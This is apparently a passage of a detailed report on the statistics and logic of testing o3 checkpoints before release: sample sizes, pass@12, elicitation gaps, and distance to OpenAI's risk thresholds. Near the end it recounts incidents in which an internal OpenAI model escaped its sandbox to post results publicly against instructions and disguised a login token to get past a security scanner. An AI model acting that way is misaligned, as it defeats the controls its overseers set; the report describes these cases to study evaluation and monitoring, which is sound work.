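Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. If two checkpoints are equally capable, the gap between their scores will fall within the margin 95% of the time.

If two checkpoints each score 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 7 points, so the margin of error (two standard errors) is about 14 points. On the 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI used, the margin is about 6 points when both checkpoints score 70%.

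If the later checkpoint were really 14 points better, a difference equal to the margin of error on a 100-task test, the test would show a significant difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference (80% power), the real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 20 points on a 100-task test and 8 points on SWE-bench.

Averaging several attempts at each question reduces the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Making four attempts per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and even unlimited attempts would remove only two thirds of the single-attempt variance. OpenAI averaged four tries per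 task on SWE-bench, so if those tasks varied in difficulty in the same way, the 6-point margin would shrink to about 4 points.

### Using the same tasks

OpenAI can detect smaller differences by running every checkpoint on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Two checkpoints of o3 will mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and those tasks cancel out in the comparison. When the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share that exactly one of the two checkpoints solves.

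Two unrelated models that each score 50% will disagree on about half the tasks, which gives the same 14-point margin as before. If two checkpoints disagree on only 20 of 100 tasks, the margin falls to about 9 points.

Pairing is less effective when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, as o3's do. In Miller's example, two single attempts by the same model would disagree on a third of the questions, so pairing alone would reduce the margin only from 14 points to 11. In such cases, making more attempts per question helps a lot. For a paired test with 198 questions, Miller calculated that going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Both figures are slightly too high because of an arithmetic error, and his formula gives about 13 and 7.

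Outsiders can't do any of this for o3 because they have only the total scores, which don't show which tasks each checkpoint solved. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models had solved different tasks. Two checkpoints of o3 with equal scores could also have solved different tasks.

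### Ruling out a rise

Suppose an early checkpoint scores 50% on 100 tasks and the launch candidate scores 52%. The difference isn't significant, but the launch candidate's true success rate could still be 10 points higher. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can occur either because performance is equal or because the test was too small to detect a difference.

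Medical researchers handle this problem with a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they will accept. The usual test starts by assuming that there is no difference, but a non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new treatment is worse by more than the margin, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes. The researchers have to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption.

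One example is the CAP-IT trial, which compared lower with higher doses and shorter with longer courses of treatment. According to *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), the researchers allowed a difference of 8 points in the share of patients who needed treatment again. They measured a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The trial succeeded because the whole interval was below 8.

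For o3 the worry runs the other way, so a tester would need to show that any rise in dangerous ability is smaller than the margin m. The number of independent tasks needed for each version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 to 80% power. Ruling out a rise of 5 points near a score of 50% takes roughly 1,200 tasks per version if the two versions are equally good. If the later version is actually 2 points better, the true difference is only 3 points below the rise being ruled out, and the test needs about 3,400 tasks per version.

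Every Preparedness test whose size OpenAI gave in the card has fewer than 500 tasks. On a 100-task test, two identical scores of 50% would not rule out a rise of almost 12 points. On SWE-bench, if two checkpoints were equally good, there would be about an even chance of ruling out a 5-point rise. Pairing the results by task would help a lot here too. If the checkpoints disagreed on 12% of tasks, the median in Singh's collection, about 300 tasks would be enough to rule out a 5-point rise, compared with about 820 if they disagreed on a third.

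Five points is an arbitrary margin, though. The right margin depends on how far the tested score was from OpenAI's indicative threshold. A paired comparison on 100 tasks is plenty if o3 was 30 points short of the threshold, but none of these tests is large enough if it was only 3 points short. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds, so outsiders can't choose a sensible margin. Missing margins are common elsewhere too. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

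Readers can check the statistics when a developer publishes its threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic set a threshold of 20% on a task about removing near-duplicate entries from a file. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. The 95% interval for 4 out of 30 runs from about 5% to 30%, so the true success rate could be above the threshold.

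### o3's small tests

The table applies the first formula to o3's tests to show how far apart two equally capable versions could easily score with one attempt per task and no pairing. Where OpenAI gave no exact score, the calculation uses 50%, which gives the widest margin.

| Test | Size | Score used | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 477 tasks | 71% | 6 points |
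| Virology questions | 350 questions | 50% | 7 points |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions | 42% | 13 points |
| Interview questions, multiple choice | 97 questions | 50% | 14 points |
| Professional hacking puzzles | About 35, if OpenAI split just over 100 evenly into three levels | 59% | 23 points |
| METR's task on speeding up graphics code | 24 runs | 21% | 23 points |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | 18% | Up to 24 points |
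| Interview questions, coding | 18 problems | 50% | 33 points |

The margins at the bottom of the table are rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard formula is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends methods designed for small samples. For METR's 5 cheating runs out of 24, the standard formula gives a range of 5% to 37% for the true rate, and the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 9% to 40%. Even if a later checkpoint had cheated in twice as many runs (10 of 24), the difference would not be statistically significant.

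The 18 coding problems have the widest margin, but this hardly matters because o3's score was already near-perfect.

OpenAI split PaperBench's 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, but tasks from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a model that can't get a paper's code to run will fail many of that paper's tasks. The margin on o3's score of 18% would be under 1 point if the tasks were independent, and about 17 points if all the tasks from each paper succeeded or failed together. The true margin is somewhere in between. Miller found the same problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

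The cyber range has only two simulated networks. On the larger one, o3 failed all 30 attempts without help, but a model with a 10% success rate would have about a 4% chance of doing the same. The result therefore barely rules out a 10% success rate, and at that rate an attacker with 12 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Several variants of o3 failed, which makes such a high rate less likely. More attempts would narrow the estimate for this network but would show very little about how o3 would do on others.

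### What OpenAI's intervals leave out

OpenAI gave 95% confidence intervals for its pass@1 scores, which measure how often a model succeeds in a single attempt. It calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which involved drawing at random from the model's recorded attempts at each problem and recalculating the score, many times over. The intervals show how much the recalculated scores vary.

OpenAI warned that this method captures the randomness between attempts at the same problems, but not all of the variation between problems. If a model always solves the same 10 problems on a 20-problem test and always fails the other 10, every recalculated score is 50% and the interval has zero width. A new set of 20 similar problems could still easily produce a score of 30% or 70%.

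OpenAI added that the intervals can be too narrow when a problem's success rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. The method does not work with a single attempt per problem, because there is only one result to draw from.

These intervals are more useful for comparing two checkpoints on the same problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. So OpenAI's method may cover most of the uncertainty about whether o3's performance changed on those particular problems, but it doesn't cover whether its ability in hacking or biology changed in general, which the Safety Advisory Group had to judge.

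Confidence intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 5 points should be about 8 to 12.5 points.

### What twelve attempts do to a score

OpenAI scored the hacking puzzles by pass@12. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 is 1 − (1 − p)¹².

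| Success on one attempt | Success within 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 40% | 99.8% |

If further training raises the single-attempt success rate from 5% to 10%, pass@12 rises by 26 points. A much larger improvement, from 20% to 40%, raises pass@12 by only 7 points. Pass@12 can therefore exaggerate a change on hard puzzles and hide one on easier puzzles.

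The score also provides little information about how reliable o3 is. To score 59% on the professional puzzles, o3 could have always solved 59% of them and never solved the rest, in which case a slightly better checkpoint would get almost the same score. It could also have had about a 7% chance of solving any given puzzle on each attempt, in which case a slightly better checkpoint would score much higher.

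Pass@12 is still a reasonable choice for a safety test, because an attacker can keep trying. But for readers to compare checkpoints, OpenAI would need to publish the single-attempt rates as well. It ran 16 attempts at each puzzle, so it already has the data.

### Scores that change when the weights don't

A model's score can change when the same test is run again. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that this difference can be larger than the reported gap between two models. Testers can average this noise away, but they can easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

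This happened with SWE-Lancer, the test of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI released a corrected version on 17 July 2025, and on 28 July it noted in the o3 card that it had updated the results.

| | Original card, April 2025 | Revised card, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum earnings | $500,800 | $453,800 |
| Attempts | One per task | Average of three runs |
| Internet connection while the test runs | Required | Not required |
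| Why o4-mini did badly at choosing between proposed fixes | It often misidentified the cause of the bug | It did not follow the submission format |

In April, OpenAI warned that the results might vary significantly between runs. In July, it identified the internet connection as a main source of that variation and said the update fixed several problems that had affected the earnings figures. The text of the original card gives no earnings for o3, but the test clearly changed a lot. The maximum fell by $47,000, more than half of the $86,100 that the o3 launch candidate earned on the corrected version.

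The last row of the table is the most surprising. In April, OpenAI's explanation suggested that o4-mini was bad at diagnosing bugs, but by July the company thought better elicitation might raise the score. A reader who took the April result as a measure of ability would have been wrong, even if OpenAI had tested exactly the model it released.

OpenAI also fixed a grading error in its pull request test, but it didn't rerun the older models. It estimated that they might gain 1 to 5 points under the corrected grading. A shift of that size could hide an improvement between checkpoints or be mistaken for one.

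The effect can be far bigger. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from a fixed set of responses to a mathematics test, the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The effect can also be tiny, as when Anthropic improved its cheating detection in 2026 and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Scores from different system cards are also hard to compare. When an older model's score changes from one card to the next, the cause could be new weights, a corrected test or chance. In the o3 card, OpenAI noted that its figures for o1 came from the latest version of that model and might differ slightly from those published at launch. OpenAI included a similar note in its 2026 card for GPT-5.6.

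The remedy is to run both checkpoints on the same version of the test with the same settings. OpenAI can do this for o3 as long as it keeps the old weights, but outsiders never had access to most of the earlier checkpoints.

### Measurements across a series of checkpoints

OpenAI ran its tests on o3 throughout training, so it should have a series of scores for each test. A series is more useful than a single pair of scores because it shows both the trend and the usual scatter around it. Public examples of such series seem to be very rare, at least for dangerous capabilities.

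Anthropic, which has described checkpoint testing in the most detail, tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet: an early one with little fine-tuning, two helpful-only models, two release candidates and the final model. Some were more capable at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, others at hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports the same pattern. So the last checkpoint isn't necessarily the strongest in every category, and a stable hacking score is weak evidence that biology skills have stayed the same.

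For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score that any version had achieved. This rule is cautious, partly because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true success rate. If six versions each had a true success rate of 50% and took separate 100-task tests, the highest score would average about 56%.

Anthropic had also run trials that were too expensive to repeat, which measured how much an earlier version helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Instead of repeating them on the final model, it checked that the final model's automated scores fell within the range of the earlier version's scores. That is a sensible check, and it is more than OpenAI described for o3. But failing to find a difference this way doesn't establish that any difference is smaller than a chosen margin, and automated questions may miss a change in how well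 a model guides a person through a long task.

Both Anthropic cards mostly give results for the final models, so readers can't tell how much the versions differed. xAI (2026) tested Grok 4.20 throughout training but likewise reported results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it said otherwise. Apollo's comparison of two Claude Opus 4 checkpoints gives figures for both, but it measured scheming, which may change during training differently from hacking or biology skills.

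Researchers have published much more about ordinary benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures a benchmark's noise by how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a training run. This variation was a good guide to the noise across the whole run and to the differences between models trained from different random starting points. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how that model's developers applied the method to the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. They dropped some tests, including a set of yes-or-no questions on which models kept switching between favouring the more common answer and the less common one.

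The prompt and scoring method can also suit one checkpoint better than another. *No Second Run* (2026) tracked a model's scores on HumanEval, a programming test, under several testing methods, and the method that gave the best score at one checkpoint did not always do so at another. A tester who uses one method throughout could therefore see scores rise or fall partly because the method suits some checkpoints better than others. The paper recommends taking the highest score across methods as a better estimate of what the model can do.

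These benchmark studies deal mainly with pre-training, while the late changes to o3 came from post-training, so their method applies to o3 but their figures don't. OpenAI could measure how much o3's scores varied over the last several checkpoints and check whether the launch candidate's scores were in line with them. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends something similar for reinforcement learning, with comparable tests at each checkpoint and an accepted version as the reference for the next. For o3, OpenAI would probably not have to run new tests, only publish the scores it already has.

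## Whether tests of earlier checkpoints support the claim about the released o3

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but now had days, in some cases less than a week.

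A former technical employee called it bad practice to test intermediate versions of a model that OpenAI was still developing, and OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* paraphrases both remarks, which seem to be about OpenAI's models in general rather than o3 in particular.

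OpenAI also defended the shorter schedule, saying that automating some of the tests had saved time, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about time, since a computer can run tests in a day that would take people weeks. It answers the complaint about checkpoints only if OpenAI runs the automated tests on the final version. "Nearly identical" is also vague. It could mean that two checkpoints have almost the same weights or that they give similar answers in ordinary conversation, and either way they could still differ in hacking ability.

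The former employee's criticism fits o1 better than o3. OpenAI ran all of o1's Preparedness tests on a near-final checkpoint, according to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024). It ran most of o3-mini's tests on the launched model, and the final sweep for o3 on launch candidates. So OpenAI had already addressed part of the complaint when the newspaper published it.

### The inference in four premises

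OpenAI hasn't set out a full argument from its tests to its claim about the released o3, but the argument would need something like these premises:

1. The tests brought out most of what the tested checkpoint could do.
2. Later training did not add enough ability to matter.
3. If it had, the final sweep would have caught it.
4. The launch candidate, with its tools, is what OpenAI shipped.

OpenAI doesn't need all four. If the sweep repeated every important test on the launch candidate, it doesn't matter how much the model had changed since February or March. If late training added very little, gaps in the sweep are acceptable. Either way, OpenAI needs good elicitation and a launch candidate that matches the product.

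The argument can also be written as an inequality. Let S be the score on some test, e the ability that the testers failed to bring out, g the gain from later training, and u the gain from tools that the product has and the test lacked. If T is the score that would indicate High capability, OpenAI needs

S + e + g + u < T

Real abilities don't add up this neatly. For instance, a model that has become better at using tools will gain more from a new one. Still, the inequality implies that OpenAI only has to show that e, g and u together are smaller than the distance between the score and the threshold, not that each is zero.

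### Did the tests bring out most of o3's ability?

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (December 2024), TheZvi pointed out that to call a model safe, a developer needs an upper bound on its abilities, whereas OpenAI's tests provide a lower bound.

One of o3's results suggests that the gap between the two could be large. On PaperBench, which tests how well models replicate research papers, OpenAI reported 18% for the o3 launch candidate, 24% for the smaller o4-mini and about 23% for the older o1. Since o3 did better than o1 at fixing software and reproducing OpenAI's own code changes, it would be strange if it were worse at replicating papers. The test has only 20 papers, so o3's low score may be due to chance, but the set-up may also not have suited o3.

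The Financial Times raised another problem with elicitation. According to The Decoder, it reported that OpenAI had committed to using custom datasets and fine-tuning to test its models for misuse, such as developing biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Testing the helpful-only o3 is only a partial substitute, because fine-tuning on biology data might also teach a model new material or make it better at using what it knows. OpenAI replied that no standard requires this kind of fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. Both points may be true, but they don't show how much better a fine-tuned o3 would have done.

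OpenAI did later fine-tune a model for misuse in this way before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made seven recommendations about elicitation. OpenAI adopted five, including all four that METR considered urgent. Since outsiders found that much to improve in tests meant to show the worst case, they would probably have found something to improve in the o3 tests too.

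OpenAI's best reply is that people can use o3, unlike gpt-oss, only through OpenAI's servers, so an attacker can't retrain it at will. Testing a helpful-only model with tools and 12 attempts at each task gives a fairly generous estimate of what an ordinary customer with bad intentions could do with o3, but a much less generous estimate for someone who steals the weights, who could retrain it.

### How much did later training add?

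For o1, OpenAI described the changes made after the tests as "incremental post-training improvements" that made the released version better at following instructions and formats than the near-final checkpoint. It decided that the earlier results still applied.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon suggested that the change was bigger. Readers had noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some of OpenAI's tests. In posts that TheZvi reproduced, roon said that those tests used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released model should be better.

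Both descriptions could be right, because a small improvement in following instructions can make a big difference in a long task. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. If a model fails 50 of 100 tasks and 35 of those failures are spurious, training that fixes them could raise its score by 35 points without teaching it anything new about hacking or biology.

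OpenAI saw the same kind of problem in o3-mini. In the o3 card, OpenAI suggested that o3-mini did badly at reproducing code changes because it followed instructions poorly and had trouble with the format for calling tools. OpenAI had improved both skills in o1 after testing it.

OpenAI's staff know what they trained the model on in the last weeks, so they can tell a round of refusal training from a new round of reinforcement learning on programming. Their judgment that a change was minor is therefore some evidence that it was. Late training can also lower a score, which may partly explain why the April o3 scored lower than the December one.

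But OpenAI published no account of the late changes to o3, though it did for o1 and o3-mini. Outsiders have only the general statement that checkpoints are nearly identical to final models. So the claim about the released o3 depends mainly on the final sweep.

### What could the final sweep catch?

The sweep is OpenAI's best evidence because it used the launch candidates. If late training had made o3 far better at writing software, the candidates' scores should have shown it, although the tests were too small to reveal a change of a few points.

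The claim is harder to check for biology because the launch candidate refused the questions about operational planning. If late training had taught o3 much more about such planning, the sweep would have shown no change unless OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of the launch candidate, which it hasn't said it did.

This blind spot is only partial, because the launch candidate did answer the multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. A broad improvement in biology would probably have raised its score on them, but a narrow improvement in planning might not have.

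Automated tests can also miss abilities that people notice when they use a model for a few hours. One example is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. It belongs to the same family as o3 and combines deep research's web searches with Operator's browser and a terminal for running code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a helpful-only version did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the highest score on the questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but still scored below the median expert.

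Eight SecureBio staff then tested the agent by hand. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and analyzing many sources, and they thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

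SecureBio used only ten questions and chose ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent in the comparison. Even so, the staff noticed a difference that barely showed in OpenAI's automated biology tests. Automated tests could also have missed a similar change between an early o3 and the launch candidate.

### Did OpenAI ship what it tested?

OpenAI probably released the o3 launch candidate unchanged, though it hasn't said so outright. Ted Sanders's assurance about the API, which Willison (2025) reproduced, covers changes made after the release, not any made between the sweep and the release.

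A difference in tools between the tested and released versions is a bigger concern than a difference in weights. In April, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 59% of a set of factual questions about people correctly and made up answers to 33%. In July, OpenAI gave figures of 96.6% and 2.4% for o3 with browsing, and explained that the April figures came from o3 without it. The April figures would therefore have been a very inaccurate description of o3 in ChatGPT, even if the weights were the same.

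These questions are an extreme case because a search engine can find the answers. Browsing made much less difference to the score on practical laboratory knowledge, and o3 failed on the larger simulated network with or without it. That makes it less likely that tests without browsing missed a dangerous ability.

A product can also change during testing. Partway through SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, the system apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the affected questions fell below o3's, and for a while SecureBio was measuring a weaker version of the product even though it had access to the right one.

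### The case for testing early

The former employee's complaint suggests that developers should test exactly what they release. That's a good rule for automated tests, which OpenAI can repeat easily, but it would do some harm if applied to slower tests.

Some problems take a long time to find. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, as Windows Central reported. If OpenAI could test only finished models, it would have to delay each release for months or skip tests that take that long. Given the competition it faces, it would probably skip the tests.

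Early access also lets testers influence the model. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside red teamers tested snapshots from different stages of training over several months, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI wrote in a safety update that it turned the weaknesses they found in earlier checkpoints into tests for later ones. If testers see only the final version, fixing a weakness they report requires more training, which produces a version they haven't tested. Repeating every slow test after every fix might delay the release indefinitely.

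Testing earlier checkpoints also gives a company more time to build safeguards. If it finds a dangerous ability in February in a model due in April, it has two months to build them.

An early helpful-only model may be more dangerous than the final product because it doesn't refuse. If it falls well short of a threshold, a later version with refusals will often fall short too, which makes an early test more cautious than it first appears. That result isn't guaranteed, since the launched o3-mini scored slightly higher than its helpful-only version on one biology test.

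Human tests take very different amounts of work, so the argument that they are too slow to repeat applies only to some of them. For ChatGPT agent, seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version, and two SecureBio virologists did about ten hours of red teaming. OpenAI could repeat work on that scale within a week if it could get the same people back, but it couldn't repeat a laboratory trial or months of red teaming that quickly.

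The sensible compromise is to run the slow tests early, run the same quick tests on both the early checkpoint and the final one, and repeat some of the slow tests if the quick results differ. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but didn't need to repeat the slow tests.

### Distance to the threshold

These doubts matter more the closer o3 was to High. Outsiders can't calculate how close it was without OpenAI's numerical thresholds, and METR recommended clear criteria for these in its gpt-oss review. But OpenAI's comments on the test results give a rough idea for each category.

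o3 came closest to the threshold in biology. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. It also noted that the long-form biology questions were reaching saturation, which means that models were scoring too well for the test to distinguish between them. Such a test can't measure ability beyond what its questions require.

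Other biology results are mixed. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. On the questions about faulty laboratory procedures, o3's best result in April was 43%, from the helpful-only version with browsing, just above the median expert's 42%. That score turned out to be too high. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove contamination from answers available online, and the same variant fell below the median.

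OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology 92 days after releasing o3. Fortune (2025) confirms that the agent was the first OpenAI product with that classification. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but together could push a model over the threshold. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same grounds.

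If OpenAI couldn't rule out High for an agent that was about as good as o3 on many biology tasks, it can't have had much margin when it judged o3 to be below High in April. The agent was better at research, so OpenAI could consistently classify the two models differently. But the threshold fell somewhere within a series of small improvements, and the change from an intermediate checkpoint to the launch candidate could have been another of them. In biology, tests of earlier checkpoints are therefore weak support for the claim that the released o3 was below High.

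o3 fell short by a wider margin in cybersecurity. The larger simulated network imitates a small online shop. To succeed, the model has to find a server that the shop uses to build its software, take an administrator's password from it, use that password to gain control of the web server, and then reach customer data stored in the cloud. Without help, o3 didn't get far. When OpenAI gave it a rough plan, it got much further but still couldn't take control of the web server. It completed the task only when it was given partial code for the solution. A small improvement after the tested checkpoint would probably not have fixed both its planning and its execution.

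The results on the hacking puzzles are less reassuring, since o3 solved more than half of the professional ones. But those puzzles were probably too easy. By July, OpenAI had replaced them with a newer set on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. When OpenAI tested o3 on the new set, it scored about the same as ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI also judged to be below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't say which o3 snapshot it tested, but three months after the release it was most likely the public one. If so, this test is better evidence about the released o3 than some of the results in o3's own system card.

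o3 was probably furthest below the threshold in AI self-improvement. Its near-perfect results were on interview questions that take about an hour, while OpenAI estimated that real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year. o3 did poorly on the more open-ended tests. Further training might have added several percentage points to its 44% score on the test based on OpenAI's code changes, but that would not have made it as useful as a very capable mid-career research engineer.

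Later models reached High in roughly the order these distances suggest. In August 2026, OpenAI treated updated versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and cybersecurity, but not in self-improvement. The same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. So o3's margin below High in cybersecurity was gone within sixteen months. Tests of an old checkpoint were good enough evidence for o3 but would not have been for its successors.

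### Two invented cases

Suppose OpenAI tests a helpful-only checkpoint in early March and it scores 50% on a biology test with a threshold of 70%. The only training after that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. In April, the launch candidate refuses nearly everything and scores 5%.

The March result is still good evidence, and better than the April one, because it measures what an attacker could get from the model after finding a way around its refusals. The April figure of 5% mostly measures how often the model refuses plain requests. Any March result about the model's behaviour, such as how often it gave unsafe answers, is out of date because the released model should be safer.

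Suppose instead that the late training improves tool use. A hacking task takes 20 steps, and the model has to get every one right. In March it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, so it completes the task 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. By April it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, so it completes the task 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time.

The model's success rate has tripled, but its knowledge of hacking has not increased, so a multiple-choice test might show no change. The March hacking score is now badly misleading, as are the results of any outside tester who used the March checkpoint. An automated sweep with 100 such tasks would easily detect the jump if OpenAI gave the model its tools and enough time to finish.

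It's unclear which of these cases is closer to what happened with o3. OpenAI retrained the model's refusals and improved its tool use, but didn't say how much of this work it did after the intermediate checkpoints.

### Behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed

Tests of the right version can still miss behaviour that matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited use by OpenAI's staff, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing deployment tests had not captured.

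In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then got out and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

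In another incident, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and put them back together while its program was running. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replay is limited evidence, because the model doesn't always misbehave the same way. But OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

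OpenAI wrote that tests intended for models with shorter tasks may miss what a persistent model does over hours or days. It didn't blame the failure on an outdated checkpoint. The risk of missing such behavior was probably smaller for o3, which could complete tasks of about an hour and a half only half the time. Still, even running every test on the exact weights of o3 would have covered only the situations OpenAI had thought to include.

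OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers need to combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model. Its later *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Monitoring also partly addresses the doubts about o3, because if OpenAI was wrong about how much the model had changed, it might notice once people started using it. Before the release, OpenAI had already added a monitor for biological and chemical risks, although a model below High didn't require one. Testers flagged 309 unsafe conversations in about a thousand hours of red teaming, and in OpenAI's simulation the monitor blocked all but four. The simulation didn't include attackers who change their approach after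 being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human reviewers for those.

However, the 2026 incidents involved a few employees, and OpenAI could pause the model before much had gone wrong, whereas o3 was released to the public. Although OpenAI can withdraw a public model, as it did with an o4-mini snapshot in June 2025, it can't take back dangerous instructions that someone has already copied. Monitoring after release is therefore least able to make up for a mistaken test in biology, where o3 was closest to the threshold.
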